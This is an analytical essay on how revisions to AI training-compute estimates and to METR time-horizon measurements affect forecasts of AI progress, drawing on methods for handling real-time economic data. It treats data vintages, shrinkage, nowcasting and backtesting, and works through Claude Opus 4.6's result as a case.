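Developers often give only a rough indication of how much compute they used to train a model. After the writer Ethan Mollick published a piece about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that it would not count as a $10^{26}$-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction quoted by Willison (2025). That cost is enough for a rough estimate of compute. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $30 million pays for 15 million hours, which is about $2\times10^{25}$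 operations at 40% utilization.

### Anthropic's December 2026 statement

The broadest correction so far came on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under $10^{26}$ operations, in many cases considerably fewer.

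He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Part of his evidence is that capability can rise while pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, hardly improves. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. An outsider who inferred compute from these scores would probably have concluded that Anthropic was training larger and larger base models.

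Kaplan gave an upper limit for most models but no exact figure for any of them. A forecaster can record "below $10^{26}$" for a typical 2026 Claude model, but replacing its old estimate with exactly $10^{26}$ would still leave it too high. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more. These models matter most to a series of the largest training runs.

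The same reply shows how one estimate was revised. Vladimir_Nesov had estimated the compute for Claude Opus 4.x at $3\times10^{26}$ operations. After the disclosure, he tried a figure about four times lower and looked for inputs that would produce it.

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
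| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute, from $6ND$ | $3.0\times10^{26}$ | $7.3\times10^{25}$ |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The lower parameter count halves the estimate directly, and halves it again because he derived the number of tokens from the number of parameters. The hardware figures also imply a fourfold cut, since half as many chips run at half the speed. He chose the new inputs to fit the disclosure, and other combinations would fit too, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm the estimate. He had expected a frontier model of 2027 to start with a training run of $6\times10^{27}$ operations, and after the revision he expects about $1.5\times10^{27}$.

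How far the correction can be applied depends partly on what each figure counts. backslashN reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, whereas Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The correction also may not carry over to other companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company can't see its competitors' data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

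### What a shared error does to the growth rate

As with time horizons, an error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same factor doesn't change the estimated growth rate. But if analysts overestimate compute only for recent models, the estimated growth rate will be too high. This is likely now that leading developers publish less.

Take models released evenly over $L$ years, with the most recent fraction $q$ of them overestimated by a factor $k$. Ordinary regression then adds

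$$\frac{6\,q(1-q)\ln k}{L}$$

to the slope of the line. This is what it does to a true growth rate of 4× a year over six years of data:

| Models overestimated | Measured growth if they are 2× too high | Measured growth if they are 3× too high |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 4.4× a year | 4.7× a year |
| Last two years' | 4.7× | 5.1× |
| Last three years' | 4.8× | 5.3× |
| All six years' | 4.0× | 4.0× |

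When the most recent compute estimates are too high, the fitted line ends too high and is also too steep, so the forecast error grows over time. If the last two years' estimates are three times too high, the line is three times too high at the end of the data and almost five times too high two years later.

Random errors distort the measured growth rate much less than shared errors do. With five models a year, and each compute estimate independently accurate to within a factor of three, the measured rate would fall between 3.6× and 4.5× nine times out of ten. Random errors also scatter the points around the trend line, so the regression's interval accounts for them, and four times as many models would halve that interval. Adding models doesn't reduce a shared error, which tilts the line without adding much scatter, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the true rate.

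Kaplan's statement probably affects industry-wide trends less than the table might suggest, because only some of the models are Anthropic's. If a quarter of the models from the last two years were Claude models with estimates three times too high, and the other estimates were right, a true rate of 4.7× would appear as 5×. The effect would be larger if analysts had made the same mistake about OpenAI's and Google's models.

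Forecasts that count models above a compute threshold are more sensitive to revisions than trend lines are. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Lowering one model's estimate from $1.5\times10^{26}$ to $0.8\times10^{26}$ barely moves a trend line, but it removes that model from the count.

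### Which models count as the frontier

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The estimate appears in *Trends in AI*, dated 5 November 2026, a month before Kaplan's statement. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the evidence for the most recent part of the trend is weaker than the publication date suggests.

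A model counts as "frontier" here if it was among the five largest by compute when it was released. Revising an estimate can therefore change which models are in the series as well as their values. If a corrected estimate moves a Claude model out of the top five, a model from another company may take its place.

Another option is to follow only the record holder. Poleg plots the highest estimate to date in Epoch AI's database in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, and warns that recent months may change. A series like this has few points, and it is biased upward because the model with the highest estimate is often one that analysts have overestimated. If five developers each finish a run of exactly $10^{26}$ operations, and analysts estimate each run to Epoch AI's Confident standard with independent errors, the highest estimate will typically be 2.2 times too high. At the Likely standard, it will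 be about five times too high. So when developers stop disclosing their compute, the record appears to rise even if nobody trains a larger model.

The record for training compute can also stall because information is missing. Epoch AI's summary of its research lists Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. Growth of 5× a year would have brought the record to about $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP by November 2026. Either developers have not trained a model that large or they have not disclosed it, and the record would be the same in both cases.

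The widest definition includes all notable models, which Epoch AI selects for being state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. This gives many more data points, but the trend then also depends on which other developers publish models. If the leaders' training compute grows 5× a year for four years, and by the end half the models come from new entrants using 100 times less compute, average compute (on a logarithmic scale) grows only 2.8× a year. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis also had compute estimates for only 44 of about 70 notable base models from 2023, and models enter the database only after their developers make them public. Statistical corrections for late entries are possible but require a record of past delays.

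Growth can appear to speed up or slow down when the figures being compared use different definitions. In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6× a year. The 5× figure is for top-five models, so the difference between the two does not show that growth has sped up.

### Chip stocks and developers' capacity

Epoch AI estimates the world's computing power using three datasets. One covers chip shipments and revenue at Nvidia and other vendors, one covers the companies that own the chips, and one covers the AI developers that use them. All three measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

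Estimates become less certain at each step from chips sold, to chips running, to the share that particular labs use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, but the delay between sale and use may be longer because vendors may book a sale before the cloud company receives the chips. Uncertainty about this delay is a large part of why OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined share of the world's working capacity could be from 20% to 30%.

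A revision to one quarter's sales changes measured sales growth much more than it changes the total stock of computing power. The same estimates imply sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If that figure were 20% too high, the total stock would be only 4% too high, and the percentage error would shrink as the stock grew. But the ratio of that quarter's sales to an earlier quarter's would be the full 20% too high. Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024 measures sales growth, so it is more sensitive to such revisions than an estimate of the stock.

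The users dataset is the newest and has the widest intervals. Its estimates for the end of 2025 appeared in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), four months after Epoch's May newsletter gave rougher ones.

| Developer | Main evidence | May estimate, millions | September estimate, millions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own disclosure of electrical power | about 1.7 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
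| Google DeepMind | Google's total, and how Google says it divides it | slightly under half of Google's 4 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | An OpenAI memo, reported cloud bills, known data centers | 1 or more | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's total, and outside estimates of its division | roughly half of Meta's 2.3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Known data centers | 0.6–0.7 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

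Even OpenAI's disclosure needs interpretation. The company reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chips by assuming a mix of chip types for each year, and estimated that compute grew 17-fold in two years, or about 4.1× a year. But the 0.2 is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which by itself allows annual growth of 3.7× to 4.7×. The total also probably leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add another 25%.

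Estimates of Anthropic's compute conflict. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's year-end capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70% of OpenAI's own, while press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have increased its spending late in the year, which would make its year-end capacity high compared with its annual bill.

Compute spending figures are likely to change as company accounts replace press reports. In May, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. An 18 November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter and $433 million for the whole of 2023. The growth rate depends as much on the 2023 figure as on the latest one. Spending that rises from $433 million to an annual pace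 of $40 billion grows about 4.3× a year, but a forecaster who had started from a rough guess of $600 million would have calculated 3.8×.

Computing power doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as spending, because the price of computing changes. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% during the year.

Capacity is also a poor guide to the size of a training run. At 40% utilization, 1.19 million H100-equivalents could perform about $3.7\times10^{27}$ operations in 90 days, so a Claude model trained with under $10^{26}$ operations would need less than 3% of that. Developers use the rest for serving customers, experiments and other models. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, and Epoch AI's earlier work found that most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final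 training runs.

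## Estimating what later revisions will do

A forecast made today has to allow for revisions that METR, Epoch AI or a developer has not yet made. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Governments publish a first estimate of each quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends, then correct it for years.

### Old copies of economic data

In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) assembled the main US economic series as they stood in the middle of each quarter since November 1965, so as to recover what forecasters had known at the time. The work took about eight years, partly because publications that gave revised figures often didn't say when the revisions had come out.

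Clements and Galvão (2019), in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting*, print an extract from this dataset. These are some of its figures for US GDP, in billions of constant dollars:

| Quarter measured | Vintage 2013 Q4 | Vintage 2014 Q1 | Vintage 2014 Q2 | Vintage 2014 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 Q3 | 15,790.1 | 15,839.3 | 15,839.3 | 15,779.9 |
| 2013 Q4 | | 15,965.6 | 15,942.3 | 15,916.2 |
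| 2014 Q1 | | | 15,946.6 | 15,831.7 |
| 2014 Q2 | | | | 15,985.7 |

Each row shows the successive estimates of one figure, and the last number in each column is a first release. In the second quarter of 2014, a forecaster would have calculated that output grew by only 0.03% in the first quarter. A quarter later, the same calculation gave a fall of 0.5%. Revisions had lowered the output figures for the first quarter and the quarter before it by less than 1% each, but they had lowered the first-quarter figure more, which reduced the calculated growth rate.

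Revisions don't necessarily average out over longer periods. Croushore and Stark found that US business investment grew 5.7% a year from late 1989 to late 1994 in the 1995 vintage of the data, but only 2.7% a year in the 1999 vintage. Most of the change came from a new method of adjusting for prices, which mattered especially for computers.

Economists call such changes of method benchmark revisions and treat them separately from regular revisions, which occur as late source data arrive. For example, about a quarter of the components in the first US GDP estimate are extrapolations, which statisticians later replace with actual data. Clements and Galvão note that regular revisions are usually easier to model. METR's move to TH1.1 was more like a benchmark revision, while a developer's disclosure of its training compute is more like a regular one.

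### When later data move the trend

A forecaster's view of a past observation can change even if nobody corrects the observation, because later observations move the trend line. The classic example is the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its trend. Central banks use it to judge whether an economy is overheating.

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, applied eight methods of estimating trend output to US data. For every quarter from 1966 to 1997, they compared the output gap each method would have given at the time with the gap it gave on data from early 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. For five of the eight methods, the original estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time.

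To find the cause, they calculated a third, "quasi-real" estimate, which used the corrected data but stopped at the quarter in question. The difference between the original and quasi-real estimates is the effect of correcting the data. The rest of the revision comes from having later observations, and in most cases this part was larger. Estimates of the output gap would therefore have been unreliable even if the first figures had been perfect. Adding information about inflation did not help, because the extra parameters introduced their own errors.

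The same breakdown works for time horizons. This table uses the seven models with both TH1 and TH1.1 estimates, and measures how far GPT-5 was above a straight-line trend in log horizon:

| Estimate | Data | Doubling time | GPT-5 compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | TH1, the six models up to GPT-5 | 183 days | 12% above |
| Quasi-real | TH1.1, the same six models | 139 days | 28% above |
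| Final | TH1.1, all seven models | 138 days | 25% above |

Here the corrections matter more than the later data, the reverse of the result for output gaps. But the last step adds only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which happened to fall close to the existing trend line. A year of further releases could change the trend much more.

### News and noise

Whether a forecaster can predict a revision depends on how the first figure relates to the truth. Let $x$ be the first figure and $y$ the final one, both in logarithms for a quantity that grows exponentially. There are two simple possibilities:

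$$\text{noise: } x = y + \eta \qquad\qquad \text{news: } y = x + \nu$$

If revisions remove noise, the first figure $x$ is the true value $y$ plus an error $\eta$ unrelated to $y$. High first figures tend to contain positive errors and to be revised down, so the revision $y-x$ is predictable. If revisions add news, the first figure is already the best estimate from the information available at the time, and the revision $\nu$ reflects information that arrived later. Because $\nu$ is unrelated to $x$, the first figure needs no adjustment.

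According to *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2009), Mankiw, Runkle and Shapiro found in 1984 that revisions to the US money supply were noise, and Mankiw and Shapiro found in 1986 that revisions to output were news. The output revisions were still large. *News or Noise?*, the 1986 paper, reports that if the first estimate showed no growth, there was only 80% confidence that the final annual rate would be between −2.8% and +2.8%.

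The standard test consists of two regressions:

$$y - x = \alpha_1 + \beta_1 x + \omega_1$$

$$y - x = \alpha_2 + \beta_2\, y + \omega_2$$

If $\beta_1$ differs from zero, the first figure predicts the revision, so the revision isn't pure news. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero, the revision is related to the final value, so it isn't pure noise. If both differ from zero, neither description fits. Clements and Galvão report an application to 25 US economic variables, nine of which had news revisions and seven of which had noise revisions.

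An agency produces noise if it publishes its raw sample result, but it can produce news if it first combines the sample with everything else it knows, including the recent trend. METR and Epoch AI are closer to publishing raw results, since METR fits each model's curve separately and Epoch AI ignores release dates. This makes their figures easier to interpret but leaves forecasters to deal with the noise.

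The remedy for noise is to shrink the first figure towards the value that the trend predicts. If $m$ is that value, the best estimate of the truth is

$$\hat y = m + \gamma\,(x - m), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is how widely true values scatter around the trend and $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the typical measurement error. Suppose the trend predicts a six-hour horizon, METR measures 12 hours, and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is 0.3, which means that true horizons are usually within about 35% of the trend.

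| Measurement error, $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ | Weight on the measurement, $\gamma$ | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 11.2 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.5 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.9 hours |

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to an error of about 0.6, but the bottom row would be too severe for that model. The formula should include only the error specific to one model, and part of the 0.6 comes from METR's choice of tasks, which affects all models alike and so moves $m$ as well as $x$.

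The trend value $m$ has to come from earlier models only, or the new figure would affect the value it is shrunk towards. The formula assumes that the old trend still holds. If growth has just sped up, the first evidence will be a measurement above the trend line, and shrinkage will remove much of that gap. A forecaster who thinks a change of pace is plausible should use a larger $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, which shrinks the figure less.

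### The seven METR models

The seven models with estimates under both versions of METR's test are enough to run the regressions, though barely. Taking the TH1 horizon in minutes as the first figure and the TH1.1 horizon as the later one, the first regression gives

$$\ln\frac{h_{\text{TH1.1}}}{h_{\text{TH1}}} = -1.06 + 0.26\,\ln h_{\text{TH1}}$$

The slope has a standard error of 0.07. The fitted revision is zero at a horizon of about 58 minutes, negative for weaker models and positive for stronger ones, so it steepens the trend. If every horizon followed the equation exactly, the logarithm of the horizon would grow 1.26 times as fast, which would shorten a 165-day doubling time to 131 days. METR reported the same change, although its TH1 trend used more models.

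The second regression has a slope of 0.22, with a standard error of 0.04. Taken at face value, the two results reject both news and noise. Noise in the first figures would also have made the first slope negative. The most likely explanation is the one METR favors, that the new tasks measured something slightly different.

Using this equation as a rule would be a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6's first published horizon, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. The equation predicts that a revision would raise it to 29 hours, but the next revision, in March, lowered it to 12. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 in January, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists it at about 4.9 hours (294 minutes) in October, so the later change nearly cancelled the increase.

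The standard error of 0.07 is also misleadingly small. It treats the seven revisions as independent, but they all come from a single change to METR's task suite. METR scored all seven models on the same old suite and the same new one, which kept most of the old tasks. If the added short tasks happened to be hard for AI, that alone would have lowered the estimates for both GPT-4 versions. Those two models produce almost the whole result. Without them, the slope is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.14. Adding GPT-4o, which went from 9.2 minutes to about 5, gives a slope of 0.27, but it is another weak model scored on the same tasks, so it is not independent evidence.

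The test would have trouble finding noise even with independent data. First horizons range from 5 minutes to nearly 5 hours, mostly because the models came out at different times. Measurement error is small compared with this range, so with an error of 0.3, pure noise would produce a slope of only about −0.04, well within the standard error. Economists reduce this problem by testing growth rates instead of levels. *Testing for News and Noise in Non-Stationary Time Series*, part of a specialist literature on benchmark revisions, deals with redefinitions that change a whole series at once.

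Shrinking a new horizon toward the trend makes sense if models that start above the trend later come down. A regression of the seven revisions on release date and each model's initial distance from the TH1 trend gives a coefficient of about 0.3 for that distance, with a standard error of 0.5. A coefficient of −1 would mean ignoring the first figure, and 0 would mean accepting it in full. The 95% interval includes both, so seven models are too few to determine how much to shrink a new horizon. Saved copies of the ECI would offer a better test because Epoch AI repeatedly re-estimates many models at once.

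The best guide to the direction of the next revision is probably a list of analysis choices that METR might reasonably change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested many such changes, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Other curve shapes lowered them by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, though most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, which is a form of shrinkage.

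These effects overlap, so they can't be added together. But they are a reason to expect a first figure near the top of METR's range to come down somewhat if the tasks stay the same. If METR changes the tasks, the direction of the revision is much harder to predict. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### Models that are missing

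Later vintages also contain observations that earlier ones lacked. Epidemiologists deal with this during an outbreak, because some reports arrive days after a patient falls ill. The latest days therefore always look too quiet. Estimating the current total before all the reports are in is called nowcasting, and its basic tool is the reporting triangle. Each row is the day on which people fell ill, and each column is the delay before their cases were reported. On Thursday evening it might look like this:

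| Day of illness | Reported the same day | Reported by the next day | Reported within two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 42 | 80 | 104 |
| Tuesday | 47 | 100 | 121 |
| Wednesday | 46 | 90 | |
| Thursday | 60 | | |

From the first column to the second, the total for Monday to Wednesday doubled, from 135 to 270. From the second column to the third, the total for Monday and Tuesday grew 1.25-fold, from 180 to 225. If nearly all reports arrive within two days, Thursday's 60 cases should become about $60 \times 2 \times 1.25 = 150$, and Wednesday's 90 should become about 113. The outbreak appears to be fading in the latest raw counts of 104, 121, 90 and 60, but growing after correction. Only 40% of Thursday's expected cases have arrived, so chance alone gives the estimate of 150 a standard error of about 15.

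The method carries over most directly to counts of models in a database. Each row would be a release quarter, and each column would be the number of quarters between a model's release and its entry in the database. If past copies of the database show that 40% of models above $10^{26}$ operations appear within a quarter of release, four such models from the latest quarter imply a final count of about ten. The standard error would be about four, because so few models have been counted.

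Time horizons are harder because the delays are less regular. According to METR's log of when it added models, it added o3 on the day OpenAI released it, but took 25 days to add Claude Opus 4.5, 55 to add GPT-5.2 and 77 to add Gemini 3 Pro. The delay depends partly on whether METR gets access before release, so each developer would need its own triangle, which would contain very few models. Delays can also change without warning. In early October 2026, Metavert found that the last entry in the log was from 8 May, whereas a triangle based on earlier delays would have predicted that models released that spring would appear by late summer.

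A more basic difference is that some models will never appear. METR gives priority to evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, and it has skipped some models well behind the frontier. Leaving out weak models does little harm to a frontier series, which would exclude them anyway. But the strongest models can also be missing, because they are too capable for the existing tasks or because their developer hasn't released them, as with the unreleased Anthropic models in the dispute over the pace of progress. Whether a model is missing depends partly on how capable it is, a pattern statisticians call "missing not at random". No triangle can correct for this, because the models that do appear are a poor guide to the missing ones.

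An unreleased model has no release date, so it doesn't belong in a row. The forecaster has to decide whether the forecast is about the best public model or the best model that exists. Unreleased models are evidence about future releases if the forecast is about public models, and the public record is a lower bound if it is about all models.

The triangle also estimates how many models are missing, but not how good they are. Another index may help estimate a missing horizon. At the ECI's original rate of about five points per doubling of the horizon, a model with no measured horizon that scores five points above a model with a ten-hour horizon would have a horizon of about 20 hours. That estimate is too rough to enter as a data point, but forecasters can use it as a check by fitting the trend without the missing model, then with it at 10, 20 and 40 hours, to see whether the forecast changes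 enough to matter.

### Keeping vintages and running a backtest

All of these methods need old copies of the data, which are much easier to save now than to reconstruct later. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia still maintains Croushore and Stark's collection, the *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, which has the complete history of each variable and, for some variables, separate files of first, second and third releases. Someone forecasting AI can do the same on a small scale by saving a dated copy of each dataset every month and never overwriting it. Every figure needs both the model's release date and the date the figure was first published.

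The second date matters most in a backtest, which tests a forecasting method on past data. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR didn't add it until 3 February 2026. A backtest that selects models by release date would include it in a forecast dated the end of December, when nobody had its score.

Croushore and Stark's backtest began with the data available in November 1965. They fitted a simple model to past output growth, forecast average growth over the next four quarters, moved forward a quarter to the next vintage, and repeated this up to the late 1990s. They then repeated the exercise using the August 1999 vintage throughout. Judged against the August 1999 figures, the typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the data available at the time and 2.40 with the revised data. They were surprised that the revised data had not made the forecasts more accurate overall,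 though individual forecasts sometimes differed considerably. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, warned that backtests on revised data can make forecast errors look deceptively small.

Backtesting on revised data can make a forecasting method look more accurate than it would have been in use, as METR's time horizons show. At the end of 2025, the latest horizon in TH1 was 289 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the doubling time was 165 days. Extending that trend by a year gives 22 hours. In the revised data, TH1.1, the horizon is 320 minutes and the doubling time is 131 days, which gives 37 hours. METR's November 2026 update put the leading model at about a 40-hour work week. A backtest on TH1.1 would therefore look almost perfect, but a forecaster who used TH1 at the time would have been too low by nearly half. Some of the agreement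 between the TH1.1 forecast and the update is probably luck, because METR had changed its tasks again by then.

A forecast also needs to specify in advance which version of the figure it will be scored against. In Croushore and Stark's test, scoring against the last vintage before the next benchmark revision raised the error from 2.38 to 2.80, a much bigger difference than the choice of input data made. A forecast of 180 minutes for GPT-5 would have been 30% too high by TH1 and 16% too low by TH1.1. Scoring against the first published figure tests whether a forecaster can predict what METR will announce, while scoring against a later one comes closer to testing predictions of the capability itself but may penalize the forecaster for a change of method.

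Hindsight can also enter a backtest through the choice of statistical model. Orphanides and van Norden allowed for the 1973 slowdown in US growth only in estimates dated 1977 or later, because economists could not reasonably have added the break sooner. Similarly, a backtest of the ECI shouldn't include a September 2024 trend break in a forecast dated October 2024. The rules for choosing a starting date and deciding which AI models count have to use only what was known on the forecast date.

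Another option is to fit the trend to first-published figures alone. Kishor and Koenig, whom Clements and Galvão quote, criticize the usual practice of estimating a relationship from heavily revised data and then applying it to a first release. Using first releases throughout avoids this mismatch, and Clements and Galvão show that it is the better approach in theory, given enough data. It works less well for time horizons, because the first figures come from different versions of METR's test. Until a single version has supplied first figures for many models, it is probably better to fit today's trend to a consistent recent vintage and keep the first figures for backtests.

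Even a careful backtest of time horizons will provide little evidence about long-range forecasts for some time. METR published the series in March 2025, so by December 2026 there had been time for only one non-overlapping year-long forecast made from data as published at the time. Starting a new forecast every month would give more results, but they would share most of the same models and revisions.

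## Checking whether a surprising result is real

When a new model's result is far above the trend, a forecaster usually has to interpret it before any later data arrive. Published information is often enough for a first judgment. A forecaster can use it to check the stated interval, the limit of what the test can measure, how many tasks the result depends on, what other analyses would give, and how the model did on other measures. Claude Opus 4.6 is a good practice case because METR examined its result in unusual detail in March 2026.

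### The stated interval

METR's corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about ten weeks earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the trend predicted about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, which is inside the interval. So the measurement gave little reason to think growth had sped up, but it didn't rule that out, since the interval also includes 20 and 40 hours.

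Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether one is better. Much of each interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, and a choice that raises one model's estimate tends to raise the other's. METR therefore considers the error bars for comparisons between models a bit smaller. Anyone with the raw results can calculate these error bars by resampling the tasks many times, refitting both models to each sample and recording the ratio of their horizons. METR still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

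The interval also leaves out errors in the human times and the risk of a badly chosen curve.

### Why intervals widen near the hardest tasks

A model's attempt at a task is most informative when success and failure are equally likely. In METR's logistic model, the information from an attempt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so another pass by a strong model on a five-minute task adds almost no information.

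A model in the middle of the suite's range has informative tasks on both sides of its horizon. As models improve, they run out of tasks longer than their horizon. METR then has to extend the curve from the region where the model mostly succeeds, and any error in the slope does more damage the further the curve has to go. The usual approximation for the standard error of the log horizon has a term for each problem:

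$$\text{s.e.}(\ln h)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{W}+\frac{(\ln h-\bar x)^2}{S}}$$

Each task has weight $w=p(1-p)$. $W$ is the sum of the weights, $\bar x$ is the weighted average of the tasks' log lengths, and $S=\sum w(\ln t-\bar x)^2$ is their weighted spread. The first term grows when there are fewer informative tasks, and the second grows as the horizon moves further from those tasks' lengths.

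This is what the formula gives for an invented suite with ten tasks at each of eleven lengths, which double from 1 minute to 17 hours, and a model with a slope of 1:

| True horizon | Position in the suite | The 95% interval reaches this factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | Middle | 1.7 |
| 17 hours | At the longest tasks | 2.6 |
| 34 hours | One doubling past them | 4.3 |
| 68 hours | Two doublings past them | 11 |

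METR's real suite has fewer long tasks, so the problem starts sooner. Its intervals are also lopsided. For Opus 4.6, the estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. This is because the tasks the model passed rule out a low horizon, but hardly any tasks are long enough to rule out a high one.

METR's tasks could not produce a useful single estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and that METR placed the model at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours. The safest value for a forecaster to record is "at least 16 hours", since a suite like this can barely distinguish a 20-hour model from a 100-hour one.

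An ordinary benchmark hides progress once models score near its ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. No model can score much above 93% without cheating, and leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Time horizon estimates instead become noisy near the ceiling, and a reader can easily mistake that noise for a leap in capability.

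Raising METR's ceiling with longer tasks is expensive because METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming a good programmer could take a month off to do it.

### A result that depends on a few tasks

Even below the ceiling, a result can depend on a few tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

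One check is to leave out groups of tasks and refit the curve. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, which a developer could have trained on, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what the trend had predicted.

Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning research tasks in which the agent must optimize something, such as a training method. Opus 4.5 already passed one of them every time. On the other four, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% with Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimization tasks, so METR regards the scores as legitimate.

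So the model was much better at this kind of work, and the 12-hour figure isn't a mistake. But a forecaster who wants to extend the trend needs to know how well the model does software work in general, and four tasks of one kind are weak evidence about that.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six two-to-four-hour tasks, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Those six failures lowered its horizon to 59 minutes. The task descriptions were also public, and they covered subjects that developers already want their models to improve on, so a company could raise its model's horizon without meaning to.

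In reply, a METR employee tried a different curve and still got exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length, which widened the intervals but left the trend much the same. Having few tasks makes it hard to tell whether one model is twice as good as another, but it matters less for a trend that covers a factor of several thousand.

### Other reasonable analyses

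These are estimates for Opus 4.6 under different analyses of METR's data:

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published, February 2026 | about 14h 30m |
| After the March 2026 correction | 11h 59m |
| The same slope for every model | about 8h 20m |
| Corrected for noisy task lengths | 7h 38m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5h 20m |

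Changing the curve's shape and correcting for noisy task lengths can each lower the estimate by about a third. Using private tasks and the noise correction together lowers it to the bottom of the published interval.

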